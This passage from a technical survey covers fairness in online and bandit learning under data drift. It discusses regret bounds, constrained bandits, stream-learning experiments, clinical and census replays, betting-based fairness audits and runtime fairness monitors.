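With adversarial data and bandit feedback, regret is linear for both measures. For the geometric mean, two arms and two people are enough to prove it. The second person always gets a benefit of 1. The first person's benefits from the two arms follow one of two patterns:

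| First person benefits from | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 40% of rounds | 30% |
| Only arm 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Only arm 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Both arms | 30% | 20% |

In both patterns, arm 1 benefits the first person 40% of the time and arm 2 benefits them 50% of the time. A learner that sees one arm per round therefore gets the same data from either pattern. But the best policy pulls arm 1 with probability 20% under pattern 1 and about 31% under pattern 2. Any compromise loses about 0.0005 per round under at least one pattern, so regret grows linearly but slowly, reaching about 500 after a million rounds.

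The linear regret in this example comes from a difference in how Zhang and colleagues measure welfare for i.i.d. and adversarial data. Drift does not cause it, because the rounds are i.i.d. For i.i.d. data, Zhang and colleagues first average each person's benefit over the distribution and then take the geometric mean. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5 in both patterns, so always pulling arm 2 is best, and the learner can find that out. Adversarial data have no fixed averages, so they take the geometric mean in every round and add up the results. That total depends on how often the arms benefit the same person in the same round, which the learner cannot observe from bandit feedback.

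With full-information feedback, regret falls to order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ on any sequence. This rate doesn't depend on the number of people, and it also holds for many other measures of welfare. With five arms and a million rounds, it is about 8,300, ignoring constants. For ten people, adversarial data with full information are thus much easier than i.i.d. data with bandit feedback, where the corresponding figure was 251,000. In the two-arm example, full information reduces regret to order $\log T$, because the second person is indifferent between the arms.

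Other recent welfare results assume fixed reward distributions. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) uses a mean that gives extra weight to the lowest expected rewards, and a parameter q sets how much extra. For q above 1, the best possible average regret with k arms and T rounds rises from order $\sqrt{k/T}$ to order $k^{q/2}/\sqrt T$. With ten arms, a million rounds and q = 2, these rates are about 0.003 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

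### Limits on spending and on gaps between groups

A bandit learner may also have to keep a total, such as spending or the gap between two groups, within a limit. It can do this very precisely when the data are i.i.d. *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) considers an agency that wants to spend about the same amount per person in every group. The algorithm assigns a penalty to each limit, raising it when spending exceeds the limit and lowering it when spending is below the limit. The agency then picks the action with the highest estimated reward after subtracting these penalties.

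The permitted gap between groups can be as small as about $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.001 for a million people. Earlier methods for applicants with continuous features needed a gap of at least $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03. Requiring a gap smaller than $1/\sqrt T$ has little point, since even a perfectly fair random allocation produces gaps of that size by chance.

The agency has to know each group's share of the population, and that share has to stay fixed. Suppose the agency assumes that a group makes up 50% of applicants, but the group grows to 60%. If the agency spends the same on everyone, the formula will overstate spending per person in this group by 20%, and the agency will cut its spending on the group.

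If the constraints are adversarial, the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues applies, so much of the literature aims for only a fraction of the reward of the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain where the fraction comes from. Suppose that some safe policy is at least $\rho$ under the limit in every round, while the best policy is never more than 1 over it. Consider a mixture that uses the best policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe one otherwise. In any round, its constraint value is at most

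$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho \;=\; 0 .$$

The mixture therefore meets the constraint in every round and, if rewards are nonnegative, earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best policy's reward. A learner can compete with the mixture even when everything is adversarial.

For fairness constraints, this fraction is small because $\rho$ can't exceed the permitted gap. With a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, the fraction is at most 0.05/1.05, or less than 5% of the best policy's reward.

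Stradi and colleagues' own algorithms, from February 2026, do better when the constraints change only a little. C measures this change as the total distance between the arms' average constraint values in each round and the fixed values that best fit the whole sequence. For example, if one lending rule's gap is 10 percentage points from its usual level in each of 10,000 rounds, those rounds add 1,000 to C. The losses may be fully adversarial, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

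If the learner sees the constraint values of all arms after each round, regret and hard violation are both of order $\sqrt T + C$. If it sees only those of the arm it pulled, it must first explore at random for about $T^\beta$ rounds, where the designer chooses $\beta$. Regret is then of order $T^\beta + C\,T^{1-\beta}$. The table shows the average regret per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

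| C | All constraint values seen | Only the chosen arm's, $\beta = 1/2$ | Only the chosen arm's, $\beta = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | no guarantee | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | no guarantee | 0.35 |

With $\beta = 1/2$, the guarantee disappears once $C$ reaches $\sqrt T$. Longer exploration makes the learner less sensitive to change, but it increases regret when nothing changes, and it raises the bound on violations from order $\sqrt T + C$ to order $T^{3/4} + C$.

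For demographic parity, a lender that chooses among fixed rules is in the favorable first column because it can work out from the applications alone whom each rule would have approved. It therefore sees every rule's gap, even for rules it didn't use. Stradi and colleagues show that the $\sqrt T + C$ rate still holds when the learner sees all the constraint values but only the chosen arm's loss. This doesn't extend to equalized odds, which a lender with one-sided feedback can't check even for the rule it used.

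These algorithms are better suited to temporary disturbances than to lasting drift. If a recession permanently changes one rule's gap by 10 points halfway through the sequence, C is 0.05T. Even if the lender sees every constraint value, the bound then allows an average regret and an average violation of about 0.05 per round, however long the lender continues, and a violation of 0.05 is as large as the permitted gap.

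## Experiments on data streams

Most experiments on fair stream learning use test-then-train. The learner predicts a person's outcome, the researchers record the prediction, and then the learner trains on that person. Every prediction is therefore about someone new to the learner, so the researchers need no separate test set. The design follows the full-information protocol of the proofs, except that the people come from a dataset. The amount of drift depends on how the researchers order or alter that dataset.

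### How researchers produce drift

The simplest way to create a data stream is to shuffle a static dataset, as Lammers and colleagues did for Continuous Fair SMOTE. Kher and colleagues instead drew 50,000 people at random, with replacement, in each of 10,000 runs. These streams show how a learner behaves while it learns about a fixed population, but they contain no drift.

Another method is to alter the data at a chosen point. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) estimates how features depend on one another, changes some of those dependencies, and samples new people from the result. Its streams based on the Adult income dataset have about 48,800 people and switch from the original distribution to the altered one after 25,000. The researchers know exactly what changed and when, because the change is artificial. In *CaDrift*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) generate entirely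 artificial streams in a similar way. They find that accuracy tends to drop after a shift and then gradually recover, but they don't measure fairness.

Researchers can also move the learner between real populations. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2021 census data to study shifts between US states. The differences between states are real, but they are not changes over time, and the model is tested on one shift instead of a continuing stream.

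Real time stamps preserve whatever drift occurred. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, trains a model on all earlier years of loan data and tests it on the next, for the years 2015 to 2024. This resembles what a lender would do, although John names no lender or public source when describing the data. With real time stamps, however, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell which caused a gap.

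Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, complain that existing benchmarks either lack controlled drift or don't resemble real data.

### Continuous Fair SMOTE

In streams, one outcome is often rare, and even rarer in one group. Continuous Fair SMOTE (CFSMOTE) addresses this problem. In the Adult and KDD Census datasets, the task is to predict who has a high income, and the groups are men and women. Only 24% of the 48,842 people in Adult have a high income, and only 6% of the 299,285 in KDD Census do. A learner that predicted a low income for everyone in KDD Census would be 94% accurate.

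CFSMOTE changes the training data and leaves the learner itself alone:

1. It keeps a window of recent people, divided into men and women with high and low incomes.
2. If one of these four subgroups makes up less than 24.5% of the window, it creates artificial members by blending real ones with similar members of the same subgroup.
3. Before the learner trains on anyone, real or artificial, CFSMOTE compares the prediction for that person with the prediction for the same person with the other sex. If the two differ, it discards the example.
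4. Drift detectors shorten the window when the mix of outcomes or sexes changes, and reset the learner when its errors increase.

The shuffled streams contained no real drift for step 4 to detect, so the experiments test only the other three steps.

The first baseline is C-SMOTE, which balances the two outcomes but ignores sex. On Adult, CFSMOTE reduced the gap in false negative rates from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0 and the gap in false positive rates from 22.3 to 12.4. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. On KDD Census, the false negative gap fell from 9.0 points to 1.3, the false positive gap fell from 7.1 to 3.3, and balanced accuracy rose slightly.

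The second comparison is with learners designed for fairness. FABBOO, from *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021), adjusts its decision boundary to close one chosen gap. Lammers and colleagues ran a separate version for each of two gaps. FAHT is a decision tree that takes demographic parity into account when it splits the data. The table gives the averages over ten shuffles of Adult, with gaps in percentage points.

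| | CFSMOTE | FABBOO for equal false negative rates | FABBOO for parity | FAHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| Gap in false negative rates | 2.3 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 20.8 | 18.3 | 0.2 | 17.2 |
| Effect of switching a person's sex | 3.3 | 8.5 | 30.3 | 1.3 |

The first version of FABBOO came closer to equalized odds than CFSMOTE. Its gaps in both error rates were smaller on Adult, though the difference in false negatives was within the variation between runs. On KDD Census, both gaps were clearly smaller (1.8 against 4.8, and 1.1 against 4.1). CFSMOTE had higher balanced accuracy, by 0.5 points on Adult and 2.3 on KDD Census, and its predictions depended less on a person's sex.

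The conflict between parity and equalized odds agrees with the theory. About 30% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women have a high income. A learner with CFSMOTE's overall false positive and false negative rates in both groups would still predict a high income about 11 percentage points more often for men than for women. The parity version of FABBOO removes the gap in positive predictions but has a gap of 18 percentage points in false negative rates.

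Lammers, Vaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning*, criticize the field for mostly judging each algorithm by the one measure it optimizes. The CFSMOTE experiments avoid this mistake but use only two datasets, both for predicting income. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) shows that when researchers test on only a few datasets, their choice of datasets can determine which of two drift detectors looks better.

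### One score for the whole stream

The CFSMOTE study reports each fairness measure as a single figure for the whole stream. This loses little information on shuffled data, where later people resemble earlier ones, but can be very misleading under drift.

Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, show this with altered versions of Adult and of a smaller dataset on students. Each stream contains several abrupt changes. They compare the usual whole-stream score with the average gap within stretches that contain no drift. To find those stretches without being told where they are, they use a change detector that looks only at outcomes and group membership. The gaps in positive predictions, in percentage points, were:

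| Stream | Whole stream | Detected stretches | True stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender switch | 3.1 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Adult, debiasing | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Student, support for boys | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Student, adjusted grades | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the first stream, the bias changes direction, so most of it cancels and the whole-stream score is only a ninth of the typical gap. The same cancellation makes plain sums differ from hard violation in the theorems on long-term constraints. In the third stream, the detector found no change, and its score missed half of the gap.

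The corresponding figures for error rates are hard to trust. In the first stream, the average gap in false negative rates is 75 points, plus or minus 72. If the 72 is a standard deviation, it must be wrong, because ten values between 0 and 100 with a mean of 75 can have a standard deviation of at most about 46. The figures for positive predictions don't have this problem.

Cutting the stream into windows of equal length is simpler but leaves researchers too much choice. On one stream of student data, FABBOO's gap in false negative rates ranged from about 2 to 9 points, depending on the length and overlap of the windows. Short windows exaggerate unfairness because chance differences between groups count as gaps whichever group they favor, while long windows can hide drift.

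Scoring each drift-free stretch separately can also miss unfairness. In the two-phase counterexample to equalized odds, if a detector split the stream at the change, there would be no gap in false negative rates within either phase, but the gap over the whole stream would be 37.5 points. Each score can detect unfairness that the other misses, so a study of drifting streams should report both.

### The meta-learning experiments of 2022 to 2024

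Some earlier experiments measured fairness over time. Zhao and colleagues tested FairSAOML, which combines learners that restart at different intervals, on batches of people from changing environments. They evaluated the current model on each new batch before updating it.

Zhao and colleagues' first dataset contains police stops in New York, with race as the protected attribute. Each borough has 32 ten-day batches. One stream goes from Brooklyn to Manhattan to Staten Island, and the gap between Black and non-Black people in the data grows at each step. The other goes from the Bronx to Queens to Staten Island, and the gap shrinks. Their second dataset, MovieLens, has 100,000 film ratings, with gender as the protected attribute. They joined three copies of it and multiplied every unprotected feature in the middle copy by −1.

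FairSAOML adapted after the changes and ended with the best combination of accuracy and fairness, though it did not lead on every measure in the first environment. Three baselines that assume a fixed population controlled bias at first, but failed to adapt their fairness or accuracy when the environment changed. Two baselines designed for drift but not for fairness stayed unfair. A baseline that removed the protected attribute was the most accurate in the first environment, but it was less fair. The 2022 paper presents these comparisons only as curves. It gives no figures for the accuracy and fairness gaps between methods, how far fairness fell just after a change, or how many batches it took to recover.

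By the last batches, FairSAOML's ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions was above 0.8. That standard is lenient, since a lender would meet it by approving 50% of one group and 40% of the other. In the 2022 plots, higher ratios count as better, even though 1.25 is as unequal as 0.8. Zhao, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness*, fix this by inverting ratios above 1, and otherwise use the same datasets and batches.

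The timing of the changes in the police data happens to favor FairSAOML. Its six learners restart every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 batches, so all six restart together at batches 33 and 65, exactly when the borough changes. In real data, drift won't line up with the restarts in this way.

MovieLens mostly avoids this coincidence, but its third copy of the data is identical to the first. The learner has therefore already trained on the ratings in the last 30 batches, and good results there may partly reflect memory. Multiplying features by −1 is also a strange kind of drift, because it reverses how the features relate to the ratings but leaves each group's share of positive ratings unchanged.

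The experiments also raise doubts about how FairSAOML adapts. In theory, recently restarted learners help it react to change, but in the tests the learners with the longest intervals received the most weight, and their weight kept growing. When Zhao and colleagues added longer intervals on MovieLens, fairness was slightly better in the first environment but worse in the last. They attribute the worse result to learners that mixed data from two environments, a problem that restarting is meant to solve.

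### What changes when outcomes are late or missing

In the CFSMOTE and FairSAOML experiments, the learner receives every person's outcome. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) says it is unrealistic to assume that outcomes arrive immediately in practical streams, and that evaluating a learner only on cases with known outcomes produces selection bias.

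This bias can make the evaluation worthless for a lender or employer with one-sided feedback. A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approved, so its measured false negative rate is 0% and its measured false positive rate is 100% in both groups. Even the learner in the two-phase counterexample would appear to satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

The learner would also have far less data to train on. CFSMOTE's error rates on Adult imply that it predicted a high income for about 31% of people. If those predictions had been loan approvals, it would have seen no outcome for the other 69% and could not have placed those people in any of its four subgroups. Even approved borrowers may take months or years to repay or default, and by then the population may have changed again.

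### How closely the experiments match the proofs

The experiment that most closely matches a theorem uses i.i.d. data. Kher and colleagues plot their learner's average regret against the number of rounds, on streams drawn as their theorem assumes.

The FairSAOML experiments don't test the algorithm's bounds. The proof requires strongly convex functions, but the experiments use neural networks and report accuracy and fairness ratios instead of regret. The bound is also too loose for such short streams. Ignoring constants, it allows an average violation of about 0.34 per batch over one borough, or a gap 34 percentage points above the tolerance.

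None of the streams reproduces a counterexample from the proofs. The Adult streams that change halfway come closest, but the two-phase counterexample also requires a learner that ignores group membership and switches between fixed, fair experts. CFSMOTE and FABBOO both use the sex attribute and keep retraining. In the FairSAOML tests, the baseline without the protected attribute was already less fair in the first environment, so switching can't explain its result. The counterexample for equalized error rates requires the groups to arrive in separate phases, which doesn't happen in any of these experiments.

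The missing experiment would be easy to run with existing tools. Researchers could alter the Adult dataset so that the share of high earners changes halfway through the stream for women only, and give a group-unaware learner several fixed predictors with equal error rates for men and women. The difference between men's and women's false negative rates over the whole stream would show how much of the theoretical 37.5-point gap remains when the predictors are realistic and the change is less extreme.

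## Hospital records over ten years and tests on live decisions

Surgical records of US veterans show how gaps between groups changed over ten years of real drift. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained prediction models on operations from 2013, then replayed the records quarter by quarter from January 2014 to September 2023. The records cover 1,739,666 operations at Department of Veterans Affairs facilities, 172,345 of them from 2013. The models predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. None uses race or ethnicity as an input.

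Each model ran in two versions, one that never changed and one with a drift detector that compared predicted with observed risks for all patients together. When the mismatch grew, an automatic procedure chose between leaving the model alone and recalibrating it, which means shifting, stretching or bending all its predictions in the same way. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times, and never retrained a model from scratch.

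### How the gaps moved

The models' results already differed between men and women in 2013. The table gives the women's figure minus the men's, in percentage points. A positive case is a patient who has the complication.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| False positive rate | −12.5 | −11.4 | −9.3 |
| False negative rate | −8.6 | +13.8 | +17.9 |

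The models raised fewer false alarms about women but missed more of their readmissions and pneumonias. Some difference is expected when the same cutoff is used for everyone, because women had fewer complications. The figure of −8.6 for deaths is based on very few cases, with a 95% interval from −21.5 to +22.5. Gaps between Black and White patients were much smaller, at most 2 points in accuracy.

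Over the next ten years, some of these gaps changed and others didn't:

| Gap | Model never updated | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy, readmission | widened | returned to near its 2013 size |
| Women and men, accuracy, death | widened | widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy, pneumonia | widened | widened about as much |
| Women and men, calibration, pneumonia | narrowed | stayed about the same |
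| Black and White, accuracy, pneumonia | widened | widened |
| Black and White, accuracy, readmission | stable | stable |

Updating for the whole population therefore restored fairness in one case and undid an improvement in another. The second case was pneumonia, where calibration, measured as the average distance between predicted and observed risk, got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating then improved the predictions for both, but more for men, which left a larger gap than there would have been without the update. A hospital that judged the update by the gap alone would have rejected it, even though it improved predictions for both groups.

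In 2013 the model was 1.3 points more accurate on pneumonia for Black patients than for White patients. Its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, so the gap probably closed and then reopened in favor of White patients.

The article plots the later gaps without stating their sizes, and reports significance tests for their trends. Davis and colleagues say in their discussion that updating reduced some of the growth in the accuracy gap between women and men for pneumonia, but their own test found no such effect (P = 0.73 to 0.75).

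### One correction for everybody

Shifting or stretching everyone's predictions doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients. With a fixed cutoff, it has the same effect as moving the cutoff. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so a model trained on 2013 data would tend to predict too many readmissions. Lowering its predictions reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real cases. This may explain why updating restored the readmission model's accuracy but left its false negative rate higher than at the start.

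The same correction can affect two groups differently. Suppose that, among patients who won't be readmitted, it moves 8% of the men and 4% of the women below the cutoff. The men's false positive rate falls by 8 points and the women's by 4, so the gap of 11.4 points shrinks to 7.4. If the percentages were swapped, the gap would grow to 15.4. Davis and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would explain why updates help in one model and not in another.

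The detector is also likely to miss a problem that affects only women, because they had 9% of the operations. If the predictions for women became 3 points too high while those for men stayed correct, the average prediction over all patients would be less than 0.3 points too high.

These results agree with the proofs that group-unaware updating can favor one group. They aren't evidence of the mechanism in Theorem 4, where a shared learner keeps switching experts at the wrong time for one group, because the hospital models had no experts to switch between, and men and women arrived together throughout. Several gaps also widened in the models that were never updated, so updating can't have caused those. A change in complication rates alone can't have caused them either, because it would have left a fixed model's error rates unchanged. The patients without complications, or at least their records,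 must have changed too.

### Limits of the replay

No doctor acted on these predictions. In live use, a correct warning may lead doctors to prevent the complication, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, list this feedback among the unsolved problems of updating clinical models.

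They also followed two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which flags patients at risk of suicidal behavior. In that model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to about 136 because the hospital had started to apply the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients it originally scored, the number was still about 22. They did not compare demographic groups, but a gap between groups could also change because the hospital scores different people, even if the model works as well as before on each kind of patient.

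The small number of women limits the surgery study as well. Each quarter had about 3,700 operations on women and fewer than 40 deaths among them. A false negative rate of 20% measured on 40 deaths has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The study also had 108 possible trends in gaps to test, from nine measures, three outcomes, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model. Davis and colleagues, who call the study exploratory, used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 but did not otherwise correct for the number of comparisons, so about one trend could appear significant by chance.

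None of the model versions was designed to be fair, so the study can show that gaps change under ordinary maintenance, but not whether any of the fair learners in the proofs would have kept them stable.

### Census and property records

Gaps between groups don't always change over time. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from 2014 US census data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between White and Black people in the rate of positive predictions stayed essentially constant. Models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. Moving a model from one state to another had much less predictable effects.

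This stability may be more a property of demographic parity than of fairness in general. A fixed model's rate of positive predictions depends only on people's recorded features, and those features may hardly have changed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) measured year-to-year shift within states in the same census survey and found it was about 0.1 for the outcome but below 0.01 for every other variable. When outcomes change and features don't, accuracy can fall while the parity gap stays the same. The test also covered only four years and included no recession or pandemic.

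A longer census replay also compares updating a model with not updating it, as the surgery study does. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, predicted employment in 29 states over ten survey years between 2014 and 2024. When every survey record counted equally, updating at fixed intervals reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points. When each record counted for the number of people it represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points, even though the predictions were the same. Updating raised the false positive rate for Black people in both calculations, so the reduction in the first did not come from fewer false positives among them.

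Small groups can distort such comparisons further, because chance differences inflate an absolute gap most when the true gap is close to zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases per period in one group and 2,000 in the other, the frozen model appears to have a gap of about 2 points, so an audit would measure an increase of about 3 points on average instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but does not reduce this bias.

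Property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, come from a live system outside medicine. The county estimates each home's value, taxes the owner accordingly, and keeps the estimate in place for about three years. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied how fairly the county valued cheap and expensive homes. In the southern suburbs in 2017, if one home sold for twice as much as another, the county typically assessed it at a 27% smaller share of its price, so owners of cheap homes paid too much. The difference shrank to about 23% before the county next revised its values, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighborhoods while the assessments stayed the same.

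The county then brought in a more flexible machine-learning model, one area at a time. The new model removed about half of the distortion in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs. The market had already corrected part of the problem there, and the model overvalued homes in the fastest-rising neighborhoods because prices stalled the year the new values took effect. Liu compares each area with areas that hadn't yet received the new model, which gives better evidence of cause than the surgery study does. But with only three areas, the main result for Chicago is statistically uncertain (P = 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification).

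New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms. Liu argues that audits should instead follow movements in the market, because the gap can change between scheduled audits. That requires a test that an auditor can run continuously.

### Auditing by betting

An auditor who keeps repeating an ordinary statistical test will eventually raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten tests on separate batches of data have a 40% chance of at least one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having the auditor bet imaginary money that the system treats two groups differently.

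Suppose the auditor wants to check a lender's approval rates. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and looks at applicants in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. Before seeing pair $t$, the auditor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$. The wealth is then multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,(\hat Y_t^A - \hat Y_t^B),$$

where $\hat Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. With a stake of 0.4, five pairs might go like this:

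| Pair | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | rejected | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | approved | approved | 1 | 1.40 |
| 3 | rejected | approved | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | approved | rejected | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 5 | approved | rejected | 1.4 | 1.65 |

The auditor declares the lender unfair if the wealth ever reaches 20. If both groups have the same chance of approval, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise an auditor who stopped at 20 would make money on average from fair bets. This limit holds however often the auditor checks the wealth and whatever the reason for stopping.

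For the lender in the first example, who approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B, only the applicant from A gets a loan in about 34% of pairs, and only the one from B in about 13%. With a stake of 0.4, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 63 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the size of the gap or even which group the lender favors. Chugg and colleagues therefore let a low-regret algorithm choose the stake from earlier pairs, and it can be negative. For a gap of $\Delta$ and a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the expected number of pairs is at most of order

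$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}.$$

Ignoring constants, that is about 3,600 pairs for a gap of 5 percentage points and 122,000 for a gap of 1 point.

Rare outcomes make the wait much longer. To compare false negative rates for deaths after surgery, the auditor needs pairs of patients who died. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 760 pairs by the same formula. The veterans' records include fewer than 40 deaths among women per quarter, so collecting that many pairs takes about five years.

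An auditor who wants to ignore gaps below some tolerance splits the money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every bet. The test then needs many more pairs when the true gap is only slightly above the tolerance. Detecting a gap of 8 points takes about 1,300 pairs with no tolerance and about 11,000 with a tolerance of 5 points.

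### Betting when the population drifts

The limit on false alarms holds under any drift that affects both groups equally. If a recession reduces the lender's approval rate from 45% to 30% in both groups, the bets are still fair. The approval probabilities can change between rounds, because the proof requires only that they be equal for the two groups in each round, given everything that has happened so far.

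Chugg and colleagues guarantee that the auditor will notice a gap only if it opens at some point and then never falls below a fixed size. If it opens after $n$ pairs, the expected wait is at most about $n$ plus the number of pairs in the earlier formula. The guarantee doesn't cover a gap that opens and closes again, although one that lasts long enough will usually trigger the alarm.

The auditor has to learn the stake from the data here. Suppose an auditor keeps betting 0.4 on a lender that approves 45% of both groups. After 400 pairs, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its starting value. If approvals in group B then fall to 24%, the auditor needs about 425 more pairs to detect the gap, instead of the 63 needed from the starting wealth. A learning algorithm keeps the stake near zero while there is no gap in the data, which preserves most of the wealth.

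In a test on census data, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. The betting test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate and detected the change sooner than repeated ordinary tests corrected for repetition. The corrected tests also exceeded their permitted rate in some runs, because they assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. The speed of detection is hard to interpret because the paper gives the gap between two averages as 1.0 in one place and 1.1 in another, and averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by 1.1.

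The auditor can correct for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to people the sample underrepresents, but the audit then takes longer. If one type of applicant is four times as rare in the data as in the population, the bound on the number of pairs rises by a factor of at least 64. Reweighting can't correct for one-sided feedback. The lender never sees the outcomes of rejected applicants, so they would need an infinite weight.

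Hospitals have little experience with tests of this kind. *KAISEN* (2026) applies an older alarm method to gaps in clinical models' error rates. The method adds up deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The paper calls the work an initial probe and says few others have tried it.

### Monitors for a moving gap

A betting alarm means that the groups were treated differently at some point, though the gap may have closed since. After every decision, a runtime monitor gives an interval that should contain the current gap.

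*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) treats each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias may change. If the bias never changes, the monitor can use all past decisions. After 10,000 of them, it can estimate a group's approval rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers a single moment, and a monitor that runs forever will almost certainly miss that margin at some time. For 95% confidence that the estimates stay within their margins at every moment, the margin at that point must be 3.1 points. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) develops both kinds of guarantee for systems whose rules of change are fixed, and its monitors take less than a millisecond per decision.

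If the bias can change arbitrarily, a monitor can learn almost nothing about the present from past decisions, as with bandits whose rewards can change at any time. A lender may have changed its policy this morning, so the monitor can rely only on the latest decision. With 95% confidence, an approval rules out approval rates below 5%, and a rejection rules out approval rates above 95%. Cano and colleagues similarly point out that no monitor can tell whether a system that has rejected everyone so far will do so forever or start approving everyone at some point.

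The monitor can calculate the average gap over all past decisions without any assumptions, but this average reacts slowly. If a lender has treated two equally large groups alike for 10,000 decisions and then opens a gap of 20 points, the average takes about 3,300 more decisions to reach 5 points.

If there is a limit on how fast a group's approval rate can change, recent decisions help estimate the current rate. Using more history reduces noise but includes more outdated data, as with Fair-UCBe, the algorithm for slowly drifting bandits. Suppose the rate can move by at most 0.1 percentage points per 100 decisions. Under the same inequality that gives the 1.4-point margin, the margin of error is smallest, at about 4 points, with a window of about 2,600 decisions. If the rate can move ten times as fast, the best window is about 570 decisions and the margin is 8.5 points. These margins are for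 one group's rate, so the margin for the gap between two groups is larger.

Cano and colleagues review other assumptions under which monitoring works. In one, the system moves at random between a number of hidden states, such as strict and lenient periods, and the monitor estimates the long-run average. This requires knowing how long the starting state continues to affect the system. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants in lenient periods and 10% in strict ones, and each period lasts for a very long time. The long-run rate is 50%, but a monitor designed for a fixed rate would report about 90% with high confidence during the first lenient period. If the effect of the starting state takes up to 10,000 decisions to fade, a monitor that allows for it needs about 66 million decisions to get within 5 points of the long-run rate, compared with about 740 for a rate that never changes.

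*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that is given the amount by which each event changes the population. In one example, it tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. If a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1 point, each event moves the average of a 1,000-person group by 0.001. After 300 repayments and 100 defaults, the average has risen by 0.2. The monitor subtracts these known changes from the scores it observes, estimates the group's starting average, and adds the changes back. Old data therefore stay useful even when the population changes quickly. But the monitor cannot account for changes it wasn't given, such as a recession that lowers everyone's score.

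All of these methods are limited when the fairness measure depends on outcomes that arrive late. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested a monitor on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The monitor matches each prediction with later events and can require them to occur within a time limit. If the limit is two years, it takes two years to confirm that someone labeled high-risk did not reoffend. Complete false positive rates are therefore available only for predictions made at least two years ago, and knowing today's gap between groups would again require an assumption about how fast it can change.
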